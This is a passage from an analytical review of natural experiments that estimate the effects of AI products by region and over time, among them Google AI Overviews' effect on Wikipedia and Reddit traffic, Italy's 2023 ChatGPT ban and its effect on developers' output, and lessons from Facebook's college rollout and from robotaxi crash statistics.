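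Australia is the only comparison country, so anything unusual that happened there that autumn affects the estimate. The country held a national referendum on 14 October, in the second week of the comparison, and its school year ends in December. Corpus and colleagues cluster their standard errors by month, which allows for a disturbance that lasts a few weeks but not for one that lasts all autumn. Only three of their 18 months fall after the launch, so the confidence interval for comments may be too narrow. The findings on the text are much more reliable, because the referendum is unlikely to have made the median American petition 49 percent longer than expected.

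New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends didn't match those of the early countries well enough for the main comparison. Corpus and colleagues used them in a synthetic control instead and got consistent results. This is somewhat reassuring, although a mixture of at most three countries can't be adjusted very finely.

They had also preregistered the main analysis by filing a dated plan that named a comment within 30 days as the primary outcome. This prevented them from reporting whichever measure of success gave the most striking result. They added the similarity analysis later, without that protection, but its effect is eight times the half-width of its interval, which would be hard to produce by trying several measures.

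The tool may also have attracted different people rather than changed how the same people write. To check this, Corpus and colleagues looked at 4,611 people in the early countries who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. The second petition was 39 percent longer than the first among people who had the tool only for the second, but only 6 or 7 percent longer among people who had it both times or neither time. This is good evidence that the tool changed the writing.

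The same check is less informative about comments. For writers who gained the tool, the odds of getting a comment were 25 percent lower on the second petition. Corpus and colleagues treat this as evidence against the tool, because the 18 percent fall among writers who never had it was not statistically significant. But falls of 25 and 18 percent are too close to distinguish with this many writers. Gaining access also can't explain the largest fall, 34 percent, which was among people who had the tool both times.

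### Search visits to Wikipedia

Google's AI Overviews appear above the search results whether or not anyone asks for them, unlike the petition drafting tool, which a writer has to choose to use. To estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the Overviews, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used monthly counts of how often people reach each article from a search engine. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes these counts.

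The counts are by language, not country, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use language as a proxy for country. The treated group is English Wikipedia, which gets about 40 percent of its traffic from the United States. The comparison groups are German and French Wikipedia, which get about 77 percent of their traffic from Germany and France respectively, where Overviews had not yet launched. They left out Spanish because many Americans speak it, and Russian and Chinese because of censorship.

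Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, and 530,873 that exist in both English and French. They compared search visits from December 2023 through April 2024 with those from May through December 2024. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German versions and by 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 3 to 8 percent and 2 to 7 percent. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

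### Why the estimate fell from 15 percent to 5

An earlier version of the same paper estimated the loss at about 15 percent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) still cite that figure.

The two versions differ in almost every respect. The earlier one covered about 52,000 English articles and counted all page views, not just those from search engines. Its comparison languages were Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and its "after" period began on 22 March 2024, when Google started testing Overviews on ordinary American users. But one change probably explains most of the drop, and the current version's averages are enough to show it.

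| Search visits per article per month | December to April | May to December | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −663 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −68 | −10.8% |

Subtracting the German change in visits from the English change gives −663 − (−68), or −595. That is a fall of 14.1 percent of the English starting level, close to the old estimate. In percentage terms, English articles kept 84.3 percent of their visits and German articles kept 89.2 percent. The ratio is 0.945, a relative fall of about 5.5 percent, which is the new estimate. The two methods also differ when the French averages are used, giving 14.3 percent from the visits and 4.8 percent from the percentages.

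The first calculation assumes that, without Overviews, an English article would have lost as many visits as its German version, 68 a month, even though the English article had almost seven times as many visits. The second assumes the same percentage loss. This is far more plausible, because whatever reduced search traffic in Germany by a tenth is very unlikely to have reduced it by less than 2 percent in English. The earlier version also included a percentage check on its own data, which gave a fall of only 3.5 percent.

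### How firm the 5 percent is

Half a million articles make the estimate look more certain than it is. They average out fluctuations in individual topics, but they all share one launch and one pair of languages. If English readers searched less that summer for some other reason, that would affect every English article.

Seasonal changes in traffic could explain part of the 5 percent, because the study compares December to April, before the launch, with May to December, after it. If English Wikipedia normally loses more of its search traffic than German Wikipedia when American schools and universities close, the estimate includes that loss. Running the same comparison for the previous year, before Overviews launched, would show how much of the 5 percent is seasonal. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran a placebo test with a false launch in March 2024 and found no significant effect, but a test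 in March and April can't detect a summer pattern.

Under Rambachan and Roth's method, the German estimate remains distinguishable from zero if the trends diverge each month by at most 40 percent of the largest monthly change in the gap before the launch. The limit for French is 35 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this robust because the divergence can build up over eight months. But if the trends could diverge as fast as they did in the worst month before the launch, the data would be compatible with no effect.

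Changing the comparison language makes a bigger difference. Japan got Overviews in August 2024, so Japanese Wikipedia can serve as a comparison until the end of July. Over those three months, visits to English articles fell by 15.2 percent while visits to their Japanese versions rose by 1.5 percent, a relative fall of 16.5 percent. German and French readers may well resemble American ones more closely than Japanese readers do, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan argue. But the estimate triples when Japanese is the comparison, so its margin of error should be wider than the standard error implies.

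An older study shows how much languages can differ for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's availability. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared languages spoken where ChatGPT was available with languages spoken where it was not. Among the languages with ChatGPT, visitor numbers after its release were 15.5 percent higher in Arabic and 8.0 percent higher in English, but 13.3 percent lower in Swahili. Growth was generally faster in the languages without ChatGPT. That could mean ChatGPT held visits back, but the gap between the two groups is hard to interpret when languages within one group differ so much.

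Extending the Overviews data into 2025 would allow another test. If Overviews reduce visits, German Wikipedia should have lost search traffic after Google launched them in Germany.

### From English readers to American readers

The 5.45 percent fall is an average over all readers of English Wikipedia, including those in countries without Overviews. If only Americans had Overviews, and Americans supplied 40 percent of the traffic, the fall among American readers would be 5.45 ÷ 0.40, or 13.6 percent.

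That calculation requires that nobody outside the United States was affected, which was true for only the first three months. Zhang and colleagues report that Google launched Overviews in Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil on 15 August 2024. In late October it began extending them to more than 100 countries, including Canada and Australia. By the end of the study, most of the large English-speaking countries had them.

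The study doesn't give these countries' shares of English Wikipedia's traffic. For illustration, suppose Britain and India together supply 15 percent, and the countries that joined in October another 15 percent.

| Period in 2024 | Months | Share of traffic with Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| First half of May | 0.5 | 0% |
| Mid-May to mid-August | 3 | 40% |
| Mid-August to the end of October | 2.5 | 55% |
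| November and December | 2 | 70% |

The traffic share averages about 50 percent over the eight months, so the effect on readers who had Overviews would be about 11 percent instead of 13.6. Scaling also widens the interval of 3.3 to 7.6 percent for all English readers to roughly 7 to 15 percent for readers with Overviews. Any uncertainty about the traffic shares would widen it further.

A simpler solution is to use only May, June and July, when the United States was the only country with Overviews in ordinary search. The later months could serve as a check, because the fall in English visits should deepen after August and again after October, as more English speakers got the feature. If the fall stayed the same size, something other than Overviews probably caused part of it.

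### A randomised experiment on the same feature

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided having to compare countries by randomly assigning who saw the feature. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 American Chrome users and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or got around the requirement that their results are unreliable.

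Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of searches. For those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked on 0.38 ordinary links on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had removed it. The Overview therefore reduced clicks by 38 percent. It also raised the share of searches that ended without a click on an ordinary link from 54 to 72 percent. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen revised the reduction in clicks to 39.8 percent.

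The 38 percent applies only to searches with an Overview, so it can't be compared directly with the Wikipedia estimate. Overviews affected 42 percent of searches, so they reduced clicks across all searches by about 16 percent. That is fairly close to the 11 to 14 percent for Wikipedia readers who had the feature, and much further from 5.45 percent. The gap between the published figures of 38 and 5 percent mostly reflects a difference in exposure to the feature.

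However, the agreement is partly luck. Google kept changing which searches triggered an Overview between 2024 and 2026, and people look for different things on Wikipedia than on the wider web. The type of search strongly affects whether an Overview appears. When Xu and colleagues ran trending searches in spring 2026, Overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions but only 9.5 percent of the rest.

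The experiment is better evidence about how an Overview affects a search, because participants were randomly assigned to see it or not. More than 95 percent of participants in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are very unlikely to have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, covered only desktop computers, and measured the effect of removing a feature that people already knew. It can't show whether readers gradually stop visiting a site, or whether publishers write less because fewer people come. A staggered rollout can in principle reveal both effects, if some countries go without the feature for long enough.

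### More comments on Reddit

Zhang and colleagues found that Overviews increased activity on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic. Comparing countries would be difficult there because people from everywhere write in the same threads, so they compared types of community instead. Google's ordinary results include both general and adult communities, but its rules bar Overviews from citing the adult ones.

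The study followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and counted 15 August 2024 as the start of treatment. Relative to adult communities, general ones gained 12.0 percent more comments and 12.4 percent more commenters. American users had already had Overviews for three months by then, so the pre-treatment period includes some of the effect, which probably makes the estimates too small.

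The result here also depends on whether one compares counts or percentages. General communities went from 105.4 to 114.5 comments a day, a rise of 8.7 percent, while adult communities went from 32.3 to 28.8, a fall of 10.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues compare the changes in counts, which gives a gain of 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0 percent. Comparing the percentage changes gives a gain of about 22 percent.

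More than a quarter of those 12.6 comments come from the decline in adult communities. Anything else that discouraged people from posting there, such as new age checks, would make Overviews appear to benefit the other communities. This comparison is therefore a weaker natural experiment than a delayed launch, in which the same kind of content exists in places with and without the feature.

The result doesn't have to conflict with the Wikipedia one. Someone who wants the date of a battle can stop at the Overview, but someone who wants to know what it's like to live in Paris may follow the link to a discussion. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the communities with a language model, those based on opinions and experience gained 17.6 comments a day and those based on facts gained 7.7. Reddit is also one of the sites that Overviews cite most often. Comments and visits are also different outcomes,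 so a site could get more comments from fewer readers.

### Delays in the EU and outcomes closer to safety

Longer petitions and fewer visits to Wikipedia may be bad for society, but neither is a harm in the way a crash is. None of these comparisons measured whether an AI feature led anyone to take the wrong medicine, lose money to a fraud or believe something false.

In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches and split the resulting Google AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims. The pages Google cited contradicted 4.1 percent of the claims, and a further 7.0 percent had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Better-sourced answers were hardly more faithful to their sources than the others.

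All the study's searches came from one location in Virginia, and it has no comparison group. It measures how often the feature makes unsupported claims, but not how many readers believed them. It also doesn't measure what those readers would have read without the Overview, which in some cases would have been a website that was also wrong.

A delayed launch could provide that comparison for any harm that countries record in the same way, such as calls to poison centres. The EU is the most promising place to look, because Apple and Meta launched their AI assistants late there, as Google did with Overviews. If a company delayed a launch because it was cautious about European law, the delay probably has little to do with local trends in poisonings or fraud.

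When European rules delay a launch, the delay usually covers many member states at once, so their launches may count as only one. The company may also alter the product to satisfy those rules. A comparison after the European launch would then be between two different products.

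## Italy's ChatGPT ban and other sudden withdrawals

Access to AI also differs between regions when a regulator takes a system away from people who already use it. This can make a cleaner natural experiment than a launch. A new feature spreads over months, and its first users differ from later ones, whereas a ban affects every user in a region on the same day. The regulator sets the date instead of the company, and nobody can prepare for an unexpected ban. If access later returns, researchers get a second test, because any effect of losing the system should fade once people have it back.

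On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day. Ten days before the order, OpenAI had found a fault that let some users see other people's chats and personal information. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the authority's four grounds: OpenAI did not properly inform people about the data it collected, it had no legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after agreeing to more transparency and rights for users, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

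None of these grounds concerned programming or share prices, the outcomes that researchers later studied. The ban is therefore unlikely to have followed a bad spell in those outcomes that would have passed anyway, which is the usual problem with studying bans. Vancouver's ride-hailing ban, which protected taxi owners, was similar in this respect. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) add in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that no press report had warned of the Italian ban. ChatGPT's return was less of a surprise, because the authority had given OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions (Fortune, 2023). A developer who expected ChatGPT back within days could put off some work.

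### From halved output to a gain for beginners

The first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared while the ban was still in force. It used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. Its preferred measure was whether a user published a release (a version of a program ready for others to install) on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the ban, from a usual 2.4 percent. The paper therefore reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by about half. It found no effect over the next three working days.

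The evidence for a halving was weak. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer days on which one of them published a release. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 9 to 91 percent. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time looking for ways around the ban.

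*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced their earlier paper, covers over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison countries. It compares the first four working days of the ban, 3 to 6 April, with the same weekdays a week earlier. Output now includes other kinds of work besides releases, and the main split is by users' experience, measured by account age.

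Overall, users' output did not change significantly. Among less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later), the chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 8 percent. Other programmers also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users' output hardly changed, but their chance of closing an issue (a listed bug or task) fell by 0.8 percentage points from 2.0 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat closing issues as routine work that ChatGPT had made easier. They suggest that beginners gained from losing access because ChatGPT's code often contained errors they could not spot, or because ChatGPT had distracted them.

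The main finding was first that the ban halved output, and later that it left total output about the same and helped beginners. The advice to policymakers barely changed and still included a warning that sudden bans disrupt production, even though the clearest effect in the second version is an improvement.

That paper tests ten outcomes in four groups of users, so some results would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the p-value is 0.18 for the rise in beginners' output and 0.11 for the fall in issues that experienced users closed. Only the rise in accepted changes remains strong, with a p-value below 0.001. The appendix shows that beginners' working hours on GitHub rose by 16 percent, so they may have produced more because they worked longer, not because they worked better without ChatGPT.

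### Italy against France and Portugal

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. It matched Italian users to similar French and Portuguese ones and compared their weekly counts of three kinds of activity.

| Change in Italy relative to before the ban | During the ban | After restoration |
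|---|---|---|
| Productivity: new projects, code changes and proposed changes | −6.4% | −0.7% |
| Knowledge sharing: code reviews, issue reports and discussions | −2.8% | +9.6% |
| Skill: programming languages new to the user | −8.4% | +1.3% |

The fall in productivity is statistically significant, with an interval from about 2 to 10 percent. It also passes the second test, because productivity returned to its old level when ChatGPT came back. The size of the fall depends somewhat on the baseline, because Italian users were relatively active in early February. If the baseline is only the last four weeks before the ban, the weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4 percent.

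The rise in knowledge sharing is harder to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues report it as a 9.6 percent benefit of access to ChatGPT, but Italians had access both before and after the ban, so access can't explain a difference between those two periods. People may have been catching up on discussions they had postponed, or the rise may be due to chance, since its interval starts just above zero.

The skill result is weaker still, with an interval from −17 to +1 percent. It also measures which programming languages people use, and a programmer can use a language through ChatGPT without learning it. For example, someone who has ChatGPT write a small program in Rust adds a new language to their record. When people lose access to ChatGPT, they stop producing such projects, and the measure falls even if they are learning as much as before.

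### Where the two teams clash

Both teams find that the ban affected beginners and experienced developers differently. Neither finds a significant change in the most experienced users' total output, but the two disagree about the ban's effect on everyone else.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
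| Length of the ban studied | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Outcome | Any output that day | Number of actions that week |
| All users | +3%, not significant | −6.4% |
| Beginners | +8% (newer half of accounts) | −15.2% (newest quarter) |

The gap for beginners is nearly four standard errors, too large to be ordinary sampling error if both teams had estimated the same quantity. The other team's short window doesn't explain the gap, although Bonabi and colleagues sensibly object that four days can't capture the cycle of designing, writing and testing software. When they restrict their own data to the first week of the ban, which contains the same four working days, productivity still falls by 8.7 percent. A longer baseline doesn't explain the gap either, since they estimate a 7.9 percent fall when they compare that week with only the week before.

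The choice of outcome may matter more. A yes-or-no measure weights everyone equally, while a count gives most weight to the few people who make dozens of changes a week. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they use counts. The choice of comparison countries and the different definitions of a beginner could also explain the different results. The activity data are public, so running both analyses on the same users could settle much of this.

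Both teams also probably understate their uncertainty, because they cluster standard errors by user even though there was only one ban in one country. A placebo test across countries could not give a p-value below 25 percent with four countries, or below 33 percent with three. Kreitmeir and Raschky partly address this by testing false ban dates, one a week earlier and one before Easter 2022, and they find no comparable effects.

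Service outages can give researchers many sudden withdrawals to study instead of one. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study how small investors trade. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Because outages are short and unannounced, people have little time to adapt. But outages affect every region at once, and if heavy demand on a day of big news causes one, the news may also affect trading.

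### Getting round the ban

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or through Tor, a network of volunteers' computers that hides where a connection comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day of the ban and by an average of 21 points over the week, on a scale where 100 is a country's busiest day. The number of people using Tor through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

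These figures show that many people looked for a way around the ban, but not how many ChatGPT users found one. The searches come from the whole population, and people who searched for a workaround did not necessarily use one.

Circumvention normally shrinks the estimated effect, because some people in the treated region keep the tool. If 30 percent of Italian users kept access, a measured 6.4 percent fall in output would have been about 9.1 percent had nobody kept it (6.4 ÷ 0.7). If only half of the developers used ChatGPT before the ban, and the ban affected nobody else, the fall among those who lost it would be about 18 percent. But circumvention can also add to the effect, because developers who spend Monday morning setting up a VPN get less done even if they never lose ChatGPT for long. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally explained the fall this way.

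Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference because their results hold in the first week, before most people would have had time to start using one. This is weak evidence, since VPN searches peaked on the first working day. Developers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not affect. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in the others. We would expect this if some developers switched to Copilot, although the difference could be due to chance. The 2024 paper lists Google's Bard as another substitute, but it did not reach Europe until July.

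Employees may have had fewer ways round the ban than independent programmers, because many companies restrict VPNs on their networks. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI-written text in financial analysts' reports and found that use did fall. The GitHub studies have no such measure of use. Analysts in Italy also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. Comparing these two groups is better than most comparisons because news about a company reaches both.

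Circumvention also undermines comparisons with countries where a product was never officially released. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to detect ChatGPT's style in scientific abstracts, including its frequent use of words such as "delve". They estimate that by August 2023 researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of new papers on three preprint sites, and more often in countries without legal access than in those with it.

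The restrictions probably didn't cause the extra use. More than 80 percent of the papers from restricted countries came from China, where researchers have more reason to want help with English. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. The study of Wikipedia's languages treated countries without official access as if they had no ChatGPT. A study that treats China this way may therefore be comparing two groups that both use it.

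### Losing a tool after months of use

Even when a ban is perfectly enforced, the loss from removing a chatbot can differ from the gain from launching it. Suppose a programmer finishes 100 tasks a month before ever using a chatbot, and 110 with one. After a year of relying on it, they have forgotten some commands and have half-finished projects they don't fully understand, so they finish only 95 if it is withdrawn. Their output falls by 15 tasks, although the chatbot had added only 10. With enough time they might return to 100, so the measured loss also depends on how long the ban lasts.

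In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. The reduction in loneliness, their main outcome, was still present two weeks after people got their assistants back, and was larger for those who had held an account longer. At that point the two-week group also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, although their usage records showed no significant difference.

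Something similar may have happened to beginners in Italy. In the four weeks after ChatGPT access was restored, their productivity relative to the comparison group was still 8.5 percent below its earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this as lasting disruption, but the same result could appear if Italian beginners had been on a different trend from the start. The uncertainty interval around the estimate also just includes zero.

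Unlike a chatbot's launch, a ban also gives people evidence of what the regulator may do next, so its effects aren't simply those of a launch in reverse. Bertomeu and colleagues found that the shares of Italian companies whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT did about 9 percent worse during the ban than those of less exposed ones. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth fifteen times its yearly profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to fear further regulation.

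ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, so few people could have depended on it as heavily as many do now. It was also far less capable than today's systems. The Italian percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a ban would do in 2026.

### The harms behind the ban

These studies of the Italian ban measured code, forecasts and share prices. None measured the harms that led to the ban, such as leaked conversations, false statements about people and children's exposure to unsuitable answers. The studies can therefore help estimate the losses the ban caused, but they can't show whether it protected anyone.

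The restoration doesn't help much with that question either. OpenAI extended the new information and privacy rights to people across Europe, so France and Portugal received much of the remedy too. Comparing privacy complaints across the three countries would miss any benefit they shared, even if the records were good.

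## Harms that are slow, rare or cross borders

Comparisons between regions work best for outcomes that are common, appear soon after a launch and stay in the region where people use the system. Lost clicks and longer petitions fit this description, but many of the harms people worry about most do not. Depression can take months or years to develop, robotaxis drive too few miles in most cities to measure their effect on deaths, and an AI agent running in one country can break into a computer in another.

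### What Facebook's launch revealed about a slow harm

The best-known regional study of a slow harm is about Facebook. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until the general public could join in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to sign up. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this rollout to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

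The study uses Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges. The dates for 675 of them come from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges that had access, and most of those dates should be right to within two days. The mental health data come from a survey that American colleges had been running since before Facebook existed, with more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owner released only the semester of each launch, so the study compares four groups of colleges, with launches from spring 2004 to autumn 2005.

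Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and his co-authors calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100. The effect is about a fifth as large as that of losing a job.

The survey had no question about Facebook use, so this is the effect of having Facebook available. It is probably close to the effect of using it, because by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had about 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates. If Facebook affected only its users, the effect on each would be about 0.10 standard deviations (0.085 ÷ 0.85).

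The harm seems to have grown with time. The newer difference-in-differences methods show effects increasing over the first two semesters after launch, while the event-study version of the older two-way fixed effects regression shows a nearly flat line. The 0.085 estimate itself comes from a two-way fixed effects regression, so the economist Scott Cunningham went too far when he concluded that a researcher working five years earlier would have found no effect.

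Two semesters is also the limit for the newer methods, because hardly any colleges were still without Facebook by the end of 2005. Braghieri and colleagues partly got around this by comparing students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, up to two and a half years. But no comparison of this kind can measure a harm that takes five years to appear. Their most quoted estimate, that Facebook explains about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, relies on the effect staying constant for well over a decade, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

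### Harvard against the community colleges

The main objection is about the launch order. Facebook started with Harvard and other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Eckles (2023) writes in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that Facebook also prioritized colleges where a rival service might appear. Before Facebook arrived, students in the first group of colleges had worse mental health than those in the last group. The gap was about as large as Facebook's estimated effect. Parallel trends can still hold when starting levels differ, but Eckles doubts that, without Facebook, the mental health of students at Harvard and Duke would have changed by the same amount as that of students at community colleges.

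The estimate depends heavily on the first and last groups. Without the first group, it falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. Braghieri and his co-authors replied that the first group had Facebook for longest and may have had more vulnerable students, so leaving it out should reduce the average effect. Eckles accepts this point about the effect's size but is more concerned about whether the comparison shows cause and effect at all.

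The drop from 0.085 to 0.059 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the test doesn't contradict the original result. It does show that a study of hundreds of colleges gets most of its precision from comparing the earliest colleges with the latest. The comparison of students within the same college also points to harm, and it doesn't need different colleges to follow parallel trends. Given all this evidence, early Facebook probably harmed students' mental health somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

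### Why trials on individuals can miss a slow harm

A randomised trial avoids the problem of launch order. In a trial that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues found that stopping for two weeks rather than one day reduced loneliness by 0.10 on their scale (p = 0.03). This is good evidence of the effect of one person stopping for two weeks.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why such trials can't show what happens when a whole society adopts a technology. As with the Italian ban, taking a technology away may not reverse the effect of introducing it, because people can keep the habits they formed. The trials also last only weeks, too short to match years of exposure. Most importantly, participants' friends keep using the technology. If teenagers start confiding in chatbots instead of one another, a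 teenager who gives up chatbots still has friends who confide in them less.

Felton therefore recommends studies that assign whole groups to a technology or compare groups that have it with groups that don't, and suggests the same approach for generative AI. A staggered rollout is a natural experiment of this type. But it isn't clear how much group-level effects add to the effects of a person's own use. Braghieri and his co-authors estimate that Facebook's arrival raised severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 from an earlier experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook. This suggests that most of the harm came from students' own use, although the two studies covered different people at different times.

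### What is missing for chatbots

The Facebook study was possible because access depended on a person's college, the launch dates were known, and a survey was already measuring the outcome. The dates of chatbot launches and restrictions are usually known too, and health surveys and hospital records already cover depression and self-harm. But chatbot access rarely depends on belonging to a particular group. ChatGPT opened in most countries on the same day, and someone who can't use one chatbot can usually switch to another.

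As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use regional availability, age limits or chatbot laws to estimate how chatbots affect mental health, self-harm or dependence. The closest is *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which applied difference-in-differences to individual Reddit users instead of regions. People who took up companion chatbots (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) later used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But people may turn to a companion chatbot because a relationship has ended or they have become ill, and their posts might have shown more of this language even without the chatbot.

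*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey study, found that greater AI use was associated with 29 percent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms, but depressed people may simply use AI more. Differences in access between places can help show whether a technology causes harm. *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) used such differences and found 9.3 to 16.5 percent more suicidal thinking among adolescents for each standard deviation of extra broadband access. No comparable measure of local access exists for chatbots, which anyone with an internet connection can use.

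New laws may create the missing differences between regions. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of rules would burden companies without protecting children. However, such a patchwork would let researchers compare states with different rules.

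California passed limits on children's chatbot sessions in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York already required chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not human and to detect signs of possible self-harm (Route Fifty, 2026, *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*). In October it also required companies to block, for users under 18, features such as posing as a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

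Once these laws take effect, researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among teenagers in New York with those in states without such a law. The comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules to the whole country, because teenagers everywhere would then get the same product. The results would be misleading if New York expanded its mental health services at the same time.

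Age limits offer another approach. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025. A researcher could compare users just under 18 with those just over, who should otherwise be very similar. However, users could easily sign up with a false age.

Some of the teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) had relied on companion chatbots to cope and felt the restrictions as a loss. They wanted time to adjust and a replacement for the chatbots. A study of the first few months might therefore find that an age limit made teenagers feel worse, even if it helped them later.

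### When an age limit barely changes use

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, shows that an age limit may change little. Researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and again three months after it began. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or other people's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported a somewhat larger change in account ownership, from 52 to 42 percent.

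If a chatbot age limit also cut use by 10 percentage points, and chatbots harmed each user's mental health by 0.10 standard deviations, as Facebook may have done, the limit would improve the average teenager's mental health by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 310,000 survey responses in each of the four cells, compared with about 4,300 for Facebook's effect of 0.085. These figures come from the formula used earlier for city crashes, with effects measured in standard deviations.

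A study that found no improvement after such a limit would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots are harmless. From later in 2026, Australia's online safety regulator plans to publish results on children's mental health from its own evaluation of the ban (eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*), and the same caution will apply to them.

### No deaths in 50 million miles

Deaths involving robotaxis are easy to recognise but very rare. In the insurance institute's study of Waymo, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

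If fatal crashes are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have λ = 1.1, and so a 33 percent chance of no fatal crashes.

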